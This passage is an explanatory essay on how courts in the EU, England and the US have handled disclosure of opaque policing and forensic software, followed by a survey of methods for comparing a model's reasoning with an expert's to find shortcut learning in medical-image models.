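The CJEU dealt with opaque models in policing more directly in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). Under the EU's passenger name record directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each country. The unit's software checks passengers against police databases and "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns that investigators associate with terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's version of the law.

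The court upheld the directive but narrowed it. It reasoned in part that "pre-determined" criteria must be fixed in advance, which rules out a self-learning system that can change them, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review.

The court also gave a reason that does not depend on that word. An officer must individually review every match before anyone acts on it. These reviews matter because, on the figures before the court, at least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the officer has little to review. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because she could hardly show that the program had discriminated against her.

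Under the judgment, the authorities need not show a passenger the criteria while the matter is still with them, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

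A neural network that is trained once and then frozen is just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the second part of the reasoning would be a problem for both. A developer could argue that a frozen model escapes the first part because it does not change its own criteria. The judgment concerned only passenger data, but the Charter applies wherever EU law does, so a lawyer challenging a different police model could reasonably cite the judgment.

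### The AI Act's police list and its closed register

Annex III of the AI Act classes police systems as high-risk if their purpose is to:

- assess the risk that someone will become a victim of crime;
- work as a lie detector or similar tool;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, without relying solely on profiling;
- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

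A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face from surveillance footage. The Act bans police from predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows them to use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

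The Act creates a public register of systems for most high-risk uses. Police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section also contain less information. The supplier leaves out the instructions for use and the description of the system's inputs and operating logic, and the police force leaves out the summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A defence lawyer therefore cannot use the register to find out whether the local force owns a particular system or how it works.

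The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is also weaker for police, because it follows the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive. Those rules allow countries to delay, restrict or omit the notice.

A less prominent provision may be more useful to defendants. Police who run a face search on recorded footage will have to document each use in the relevant police file. In most cases they will also need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The exception is a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. A note in the file does not explain a match, but it does show that there was one, which a defence lawyer needs to know before asking for anything else.

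Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will give a suspect a right that the woman with the missed tumour doesn't have, to an explanation of a decision based on a police system. But that right is subject to exceptions in EU and national law, and police law has many.

### The police force's own duty to check

English law has approached the problem through the duties of the police force that uses the software. In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared the faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near the cameras twice, brought a case against the force. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's assessment of the effects on data protection was deficient.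 The force had also breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The manufacturer would not reveal the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that the refusal did not excuse the police force from its own duty, which it cannot delegate. They did not find that the software was biased.

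No match had led police to arrest Bridges, so he had no result to be explained, and the court did not order the manufacturer to disclose anything. The judgment instead gives police forces, as buyers, a legal reason not to use a product that they cannot examine or have independently examined. A force can meet the duty by measuring error rates for different groups of people, without learning why the software matched any particular face.

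England and Wales still have no dedicated statute on police face recognition that would settle the matter. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics and face recognition. Until Parliament passes a statute, forces rely on their general policing powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for much more, including a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes the existing law as "patchy and confused". Its examples of harm include tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and cameras that recognise people in public without their consent. The committee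 found that people are often unaware that AI is being used on them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. South Wales Police was in roughly that position when its supplier kept the training data secret and the force lost the case. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond.

### A secret score at sentencing

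When individual defendants ask American courts for disclosure, the result depends heavily on the stage of the case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The program rated Loomis high-risk on all three ten-point scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision.

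Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the program as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that without this information he could not check the accuracy of scores that had helped send him to prison, and he asked for a new sentencing hearing. David Thompson, a psychologist, testified that courts did not even know whether the program was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

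In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of risk scores at his sentencing. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, so he was not sentenced on information that the judge had and he lacked. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

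This lets a defendant check what went into the program, but not how the program used it. If COMPAS gave too much weight to old arrests, Loomis could not have discovered that from three bars on a chart.

The court did set conditions for the future. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report that contains the scores must also warn the judge that:

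- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

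Loomis asked for the weights, but the court instead required that later defendants get a written warning that the weights are secret. The warning is accurate, but a judge who reads it still can't know how much to discount a score of eight. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin without endorsing it for the rest of the country.

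Loomis was also at a disadvantage because he had already pleaded guilty. At a trial, a judge must decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Under the older *Frye* test, specialists must generally accept the method, while under the newer *Daubert* test, the judge considers more broadly whether it is scientifically valid. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail *Daubert*, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

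### Source code for DNA software

Corey Pickett's case shows how much a reliability hearing matters. In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Pickett and another man, and police later found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. The DNA samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for conventional analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose program, TrueAllele, interprets small or mixed samples.

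TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 would mean that the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not, which is different from his being a thousand times more likely to be guilty. To estimate the two probabilities, the program has to allow for missing DNA fragments and for contamination. According to Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, systems of this kind have dozens or hundreds of parameters, each of which affects their behavior. An analyst cannot check the calculation by hand.

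The prosecution asked for a *Frye* hearing, at which Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, the third-party components it depended on, and records of how the company had developed and maintained it, but the trial judge denied the request.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The judge at the hearing had to decide whether specialists accepted the method, and the relevant specialists included computer scientists. Perlin had taken part in the validation studies the prosecution relied on, and no independent study had checked whether the software correctly implemented its own mathematics. Without the code, Pickett would have had to rely on the company's assurance that the implementation was correct. The court also pointed out that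 independent reviewers had found errors in the code of a breathalyser and two other DNA programs.

The court observed that trade secret law protects companies from competitors who would steal their work, and was never meant to hide relevant information from a defendant. A protective order, which restricts who may see the code and what they may do with it, can serve both sides.

A defendant has this right only after showing a "particularized need". The judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific the request is; how the company's property can be protected; and anything else particular to the case. Pickett met that standard with Adams's detailed declaration.

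Not all other states have followed. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that rested partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never obtained its source code.

### A face match that never reaches the jury

Police often use face recognition only to find a suspect, and then build the case on other evidence. Prosecutors made this argument against disclosure in Francisco Arteaga's case. In November 2019 a man with a handgun took $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for a match to a still from the security footage, found none and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department instead. An officer there chose another still, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two of the shop's employees then separately picked his photograph out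 of a set of six.

His lawyers asked for thirteen items. These included the name and version of the software, its source code, the facial measurements it used and their weights, its error rates and how they were calculated, every edited copy of the still, the full candidate list with scores, details of the photo database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, the matching photograph and the candidate list. The trial judge refused the other eleven. She reasoned that the software belonged to another police force and had produced only a photograph to show witnesses, whose identifications were the real evidence.

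In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to provide all eleven. It held that the witnesses' evidence was not independent of the software. If the software suggests the wrong man and police build a set of photographs around him, the robber is not in the set, so the witness has no correct choice. The other candidates on the software's list might also be suspects whom the police never investigated. Although the software belonged to New York, the department there had run the search at New Jersey's request and so counted as part of the prosecution's team. Prosecutors objected that it was speculative whether the material would help Arteaga, but the court replied that nobody could know before seeing it. The court did not exclude the two identifications, so the jury could still have heard them.

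The order looks like the most complete victory any of these defendants won, though one of the items was probably less useful than it sounds. The request for facial measurements and their weights would make sense if the software compared noses and jaws in a describable way. Current face recognition usually relies on a neural network that turns each face into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, none of which has to correspond to a nameable feature. A truthful answer might have been a file that no expert could interpret. The thirteen items did not include the network's own weights, or a working copy that the defence could have tested on other photographs of Arteaga.

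Arteaga never received the details of the search. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not supply them, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office, who had argued his appeal, told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to hand over the information and telling defence lawyers to subpoena it themselves. The appeal court had expressly rejected that answer. Some developers make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements, so a police force may have promised its supplier to withhold information that a court later orders it to reveal.

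### The 2026 ruling on face recognition

The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the question in *State v. Tybear Miles*, decided unanimously on 24 June 2026. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021, an informant who had not seen the shooting identified a man in footage from nearby by a nickname and gave police the man's Instagram account. Police ran the profile picture through face recognition. Miles was among the results, although one of the two searches ranked him eighth out of ten. Relatives and acquaintances later recognised people in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified Miles as the gunman.

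His lawyer's request copied Arteaga's thirteen items word for word, and the trial judge ordered the prosecution to produce all of them. The prosecution produced four pages of search results and a letter in which the state police said they had no record of any request related to the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches or on what system.

The justices required prosecutors to disclose the software's name, maker, version and main performance figures, and to identify the database and the operator. Prosecutors must also show how police used these tools by producing the original photograph, any edited versions and the photographs that matched. The court rejected a fixed checklist, but it expects a fair trial to require at least this much in most cases, even if the prosecution never mentions the software to the jury.

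The justices reversed the part of the order that covered the source code, but left Miles free to ask for it again. Under the approach in *Pickett*, whoever wants to protect a trade secret must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a particularised need. The trial judge had considered neither step, and Miles's lawyer told the justices that he did not know how helpful the code would be. In Arteaga's case, by contrast, the prosecution had never claimed that the information was proprietary.

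This sequence makes sense because a lawyer can hardly explain why he needs a program's code before he knows which program was used. But it favours defendants who can find an expert, as Arteaga's lawyers did. It also offers defendants less on error rates. Arteaga's list included how the rates had been calculated and whether they came from tests or from real operations, while the New Jersey Supreme Court specifically mentioned only publicly available documentation. A published rate for well-lit, front-facing portraits would be little help to Miles in judging a search with an Instagram picture. The court said its examples were not exhaustive, so his lawyer can ask for more.

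The justices let the trial judge decide what should happen if prosecutors again fail to produce the information. The same failure defeated Arteaga, and the ruling does not solve the problem. A judge could exclude evidence that came from the search, which would give police a reason to keep proper records. Face recognition remains largely unregulated in New Jersey and nationally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so such decisions by individual judges matter more than they would under a detailed statute.

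### Code, error rates and reasons compared

| Ruling | Source code | Error rates | Reasons for one result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin Supreme Court | No access | No local study existed, and judges must now be warned of that | Access to his answers, but not to how the program weighed them |
| *Pickett*, New Jersey Appellate Division | Ordered, under a protective order | Records of testing and bugs ordered | Not requested separately |
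| *Arteaga*, New Jersey Appellate Division | Ordered | Ordered, with the method of calculation | Candidate scores, facial measurements and weights |
| *Miles*, New Jersey Supreme Court | Refused for now | Main figures and public documentation ordered | The photographs, edits and matches, but no account of why they matched |
| *Bridges*, Court of Appeal | Not at issue | The force must check for bias itself | Not at issue |
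| *Ligue des droits humains*, CJEU | A court must be able to examine how the programs operate | Not at issue | The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work |

The American courts have ordered the disclosure of code and error rates, but in none of these four cases did a court order anyone to explain an individual result, as a SHAP chart tries to do. The defendants mostly asked for raw material that their own experts could use to work out what had happened. That is understandable, because an explanation from the company that sold the software to the police could be plausible without being faithful, and the defence would still need the raw material to check it. The CJEU came closest to requiring reasons when it barred passenger screening from using systems that cannot provide them.

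### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness's opinion to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. If a lawyer submits a program's output without an expert, the rule does not clearly apply. The proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Under the wording in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, a judge would have to find that machine-generated evidence meets Rule 702's requirements if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The outputs of "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt.

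The proposal has stalled. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 7 May. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided not to advance the draft and that in June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory committee had scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect.

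Some critics called the draft too broad or premature, or feared it would cause long disputes about side issues. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a more interesting objection, that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This could well happen if lawyers took the rule as permission to submit a program's output without an expert the other side could question.

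Rule 707 would have done little for the defendants in these cases, even if it had been in force everywhere. Loomis was at the sentencing stage, where rules of evidence generally do not apply. In Pickett's case the prosecution called an expert, so the ordinary rule for expert testimony would have applied. The prosecutors of Arteaga and Miles did not plan to show the jury the software's output. Rule 707 also concerns what a jury may hear, and would not by itself require anyone to hand over code, error rates or reasons. However, a prosecutor who withheld all of them might find it hard to convince a judge that the output was reliable.

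## How can comparing a model with an expert show where the model will fail?

Courts have ordered prosecutors to disclose models' error rates, which describe cases on which someone has already tested a model. Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's can help show where the model will fail on cases that nobody has tested.

### An invented example with two hospitals

In an invented example, hospital A has X-rays of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a certain lung disease. A shadow at the edge of the lung is a true sign of the disease. It matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients, meaning that it is present in a patient with the disease or absent in a patient without it. The hospital's portable X-ray machine also prints a small "P" in the corner of its images. Staff at hospital A use that machine for patients who are too sick to walk to the X-ray room, so the "P" matches the diagnosis in 95%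 of patients.

Hospital B also has 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and the shadow is just as reliable there. But B uses the portable machine for everyone on certain wards, so the "P" is uninformative. One model relies only on the marking and another only on the shadow:

| Patients | Number | Marking model correct | Shadow model correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, marking matches the diagnosis | 950 | 950 | 760 |
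| A, marking misleads | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| A, everyone | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |
| B, everyone | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) |

(The split between 760 and 40 assumes that the shadow is equally reliable whether or not the marking misleads.)

The marking model's figures at A are much better than the other model's, but all its errors there are among the 50 patients whose marking misleads. These are ill people who walked to the X-ray room and people without the disease who were too frail to walk. A radiologist who learns that the model relies on the "P" can identify this group because she knows that the letter records which machine was used. She can also predict that the model will miss ill patients who have no "P" and raise false alarms about patients without the disease who have one, although she can't predict the 50% at B without knowing how B uses its scanners.

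### Why training prefers the marking

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, and the model can learn any feature that reduces them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke the pattern.

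A person would have gone by shape. But in the training pictures, position distinguished stars from moons just as well, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of the same data, so an ordinary test set can't show which of these rules a model learned, just as it couldn't expose the sepsis model's reliance on order slips. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting much more data doesn't by itself remove shortcuts.

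The marking also predicts better than the shadow at A. The two disagree in 230 of the 1,000 patients, and the marking is right in 190 of those. Even a model that could use both features would therefore make the fewest errors at A by always following the marking.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning the rule with the best score on the training data is the wrong rule to use elsewhere. They distinguish it from underspecification, where many rules reach the same score and the training data give no basis for choosing between them. Suppose the shadow at A also matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients. A model that used the shadow and a model that used the marking would then tie at A, but at B the shadow model would score 95% and the marking model 50%.

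When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns can depend on choices that seem to have nothing to do with medicine, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for medical images, health records and other tasks several times, changing only choices of this kind. The versions did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to expose weaknesses, and the team found this in every application it examined. A model may also learn whichever rule is easier. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes earlier research in which networks tended to learn easier features in place of the ones that define an object, so a network would probably rely on a crisp printed letter rather than a faint shadow.

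The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. A structural fault will probably return whenever the hospital retrains on the same data, so an inspector who finds it once knows to look for it in later versions. An underspecified model needs to be inspected again after each retraining, because two versions with identical accuracy may rely on different features. Repairs also differ in their effect on accuracy. Removing the marking in the original example lowers the accuracy at A from 95% to 80%, whereas in a tie a repair need not lower it at all.

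### Five steps from a mismatch to a test

The radiologist's reasoning can be laid out as a procedure:

1. Obtain the model's reasons, across many cases.
2. Obtain the expert's reasons independently, before the expert has seen the model's.
3. List the mismatches. The model may use a feature that the expert would ignore, ignore one that the expert would use, or use the same feature in the opposite direction.
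4. Turn each mismatch into a prediction about a group of cases, such as "the model will miss ill patients who have no 'P'".
5. Test the prediction on that group.

The comparison is more useful if the expert gives her reasons before seeing the model's, because people easily accept a plausible reason once someone has suggested it. A radiologist who first hears that the model uses "the upper right of the image" may start to recall diseases that show up there. If she has already written down what she would look for, she can check the model's explanation against her list.

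A mismatch alone doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the expert's knowledge also has gaps. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, found that several skin cancer models responded to brown spots on the skin around a mole, which no established guideline for melanoma mentions. But the spots may indicate sun damage, and a study he cites found more sun damage around melanomas than around benign moles. Removing every feature missing from the guidelines might therefore have made those models worse.

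For the last step, D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, all of which would work on the marking model:

- A stratified test measures accuracy separately for different groups. At A it would give 100% where the marking matches and 0% where it misleads, without any new data.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as the patients at B.
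- A contrastive test changes one thing in a single case. Someone could erase the "P" from an X-ray and see whether the answer changes.

The stratified test is probably the easiest to run, but someone has to think of the group first. Hospitals don't normally sort their X-rays by the letter in the corner, and they have a reason to do so once they see that the model relies on that letter and radiologists don't.

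### Additive models, whose curves a doctor can read

Obtaining the model's reasons is easiest when the model is interpretable. A generalised additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values it reads off them:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

If x₁ is age, then f₁ is the curve that converts an age into a number of points, and β₀ is a constant. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, s is the log-odds, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

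probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, works through a case with two inputs. The inputs' curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and a term for the two inputs jointly adds 0.25. With the constant set to zero, the score is −0.02 and the probability is 49.5%. Anyone can repeat this with a calculator, and the explanation is always faithful because the model calculates its prediction by adding these same terms.

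In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used models of this type to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks that researchers had trained on the same data years before. It also showed plainly that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, probably because they received care sooner and more intensively. But a doctor knows that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. From this mismatch, we can predict that if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, the asthmatic patients it sends home will die more often than the model estimates. No hospital could ethically test this by sending them home, but old records might include some asthmatic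 patients whose treatment started late.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, went back to this model, which developers had trained on data from 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, and examined it with a physician. The curve for age rises from about −0.4 for people in their twenties to 0.5 for people in their nineties, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.5 if nothing else changes. That rise makes medical sense, but the predicted probability also jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and past 100 the risk drops to that of someone 30 years younger, neither of which does. Patients just under 87 or over 100 might therefore miss care they need.

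This only works for inputs that mean something on their own, such as age. A curve for each pixel in an X-ray would be unreadable, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself.

### Saliency maps and the expert's outline

For images, the usual method is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that most affected the answer. DeGrave describes two main ways to compute one. Gradient methods measure how much the output f responds to a very small change in a pixel xᵢ, and removal methods measure how much it changes when something covers a region R:

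importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

importance of region R = f(image) − f(image with R covered)

To compare the map with an expert, a researcher asks a radiologist to outline the relevant area without seeing the map, keeps only the map's brightest part, and calculates how far the two areas coincide:

overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

If the bright part covers 300 pixels and the outline covers 500, and 200 pixels lie in both, the overlap is 200 ÷ 600, or about 0.33. A faithful map of the marking model would light up the corner of the image and score zero. If many images score near zero, someone should check what the bright spots cover.

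A high overlap is harder to interpret because the map shows only which areas of the image influenced the model. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the model used the mole's colour, border or texture. Some features, such as a pink tint across the whole photograph, have no specific location. DeGrave thinks saliency maps would have missed most of the features that his own method found.

### Counterfactual images described by specialists

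That method uses counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ to change the model's answer. For the marking model, the counterfactual of an X-ray it called healthy might be the same X-ray with a "P" in the corner.

To make such pictures for five skin cancer models, DeGrave trained an image generator against each of them. He divided the model's output, which runs from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), into ten bands. The generator receives a photograph and a target band, and produces an altered photograph. During training, its weights change to reduce a loss with three parts:

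generator loss = λ₁ × realism loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × prediction loss

The realism loss is high when a second network can distinguish the altered picture from real photographs. The reconstruction loss is high when the generator cannot turn the altered picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The prediction loss is high when the skin cancer model's output falls outside the target band. The λs set the weight of each loss.

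In an earlier version of the technique, the second network compared the altered picture only with real photographs that had received the target prediction. If photographs classified as malignant happened to contain more ruler marks, for example, the generator might add ruler marks even if the model didn't use them. DeGrave removed this restriction, so a difference between the original and altered pictures is much better evidence that the model relies on that difference.

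People still have to put the differences into words. Two dermatologists examined pairs of pictures. Each pair showed two versions of the same mole, one that the model rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The dermatologists did not know which version was which, or which model had rated them. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and described how the two differed, at first in free text and later mostly from a list compiled from their earlier descriptions. Twenty pairs took them about half an hour. DeGrave counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction, then used the medical literature and expert opinion to compare this with how dermatologists use the same feature.

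He also ran a contrastive test of one result. The dermatologists' descriptions implied that a pinker picture moved some models' outputs towards benign and others' towards malignant. When he shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs by a fixed amount, the outputs changed in the directions the descriptions had implied.

The method can miss features that a model relies on. Generators of this type are poor at large changes of shape, so they may never show that a model relies on the size of a mole. They reveal little about things that rarely appear in the photographs, such as stitches. And a specialist can only report a difference that she notices and can name.

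### Models built from named concepts

A developer can avoid the problem of finding words by starting with them. In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates a set of medical concepts from the image, and a simple formula turns those estimates into the answer:

score = w₁ × asymmetry + w₂ × number of colours + w₃ × irregular border

A dermatologist can compare these weights with her own checklist. But developers have to build a model this way from the start, and DeGrave had not seen one in clinical use.

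Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, works on an existing network. When a network processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researcher collects images that show a concept, such as several colours in one mole, and images that don't, and finds the direction v in the activations that best separates them. The method then measures how the output f changes when the activations z move a little in that direction:

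sensitivity to the concept = ∇f(z) · v

A positive result means that more of the concept raises the model's output. Results from many images show whether the model generally treats several colours as a sign of melanoma. DeGrave decided against using TCAV partly because he doubted that one direction represents each concept.

Both methods cover only the concepts that somebody thought to list, and nobody at hospital A would have listed "letter in the corner". A model with a bottleneck might still use the letter, because the network that estimates asymmetry could have learned to use it.

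### Internal features found with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find features that nobody listed. A network usually spreads each pattern over many of its activations, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero or close to it. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use this form:

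h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here z is the original list, which has 768 numbers in this study, and h is the longer one, with 3,840. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the Ws and bs are weights that training adjusts. The second line computes ẑ, an approximation of the original list, from the longer one. The loss rises as ẑ gets further from z and as the sum of the entries in h grows. Training therefore tends to produce entries that are active only when a particular pattern is present, which researchers call features.

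People name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) automates this for chest X-rays by having a language model read the radiologists' reports on those images and write a plain-English description of the feature. The description is still a guess. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that a researcher should test by changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

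The number of features an expert would have to review varies widely. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks from only ten features. A specialist could review ten in an afternoon, though a shortcut might be among the features left out. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to study why the medical model MedGemma changes its answer when someone rewords the question. Around 77 of those features were active for each token (roughly a word or part of one).

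Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used the technique to expose a shortcut they had planted. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. They assembled 1,152 training X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two halves. A language model that wasn't told which images contained drains then rated each feature from 0 to 10 for how far it marked something other than evidence of the disease. It rated 38 features 8 or higher, including ones for drains, electrodes, printed text and image borders.

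In this experiment the language model stood in for the expert. The features were readable enough for it to sort, but no radiologist checked the sorting. The mismatch still leads to a clear prediction that the model will fail on patients who have a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. The team tested the model on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of lung and drain. In its worst group the model was right only 33.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

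Witte and colleagues did not need an expert's judgement, because the shortcut they studied came from the scanner. They had images of the same prostate tissue from two scanning set-ups, so a feature that helps to tell the set-ups apart probably reflects the equipment. They trained a linear classifier to predict which set-up had produced an image, and treated the features with the largest weights as scanner features.

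### Repairing the model

Once a test has confirmed a fault, a developer can edit the model, change its training data or change the way it learns. Editing an additive model can be as simple as moving a curve. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this and used it on the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero so that it no longer lowered a patient's predicted risk. They considered this edit cautious because the true effect of asthma may well be harmful. They also smoothed the rise in risk between ages 81 and 87, and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones.

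The edit for patients over 100 lowered the overall accuracy by 0.0004 and turned two correct answers into false alarms among the 28 patients it affected. Those patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average, and the tool displays this so that an editor can consider whether the change is fair. The same team edited a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis. Its risk curve had small dips at high temperatures. The physician saw no physiological reason for them and worried that a child might die because her temperature fell into one. He considered it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviors from a model.

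Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to judge such edits. A manager who looked only at hospital A's figures would reverse the right repair, because it lowers accuracy there by 15 percentage points. Edits therefore have to be justified by medical knowledge or by data from elsewhere. That leaves room for abuse, and a data scientist who tried the tool complained that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records every edit and the reason given for it, which gives an auditor something to examine but doesn't stop a bad edit.

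A developer can also collect the missing cases. If hospital A added enough ill patients without a "P" and healthy patients with one, the marking would match the diagnosis only half the time. The shadow would then be the better predictor, and training would favour it. This works for any type of model, but somebody has to know which cases to look for, and they can work that out from the list of mismatches.

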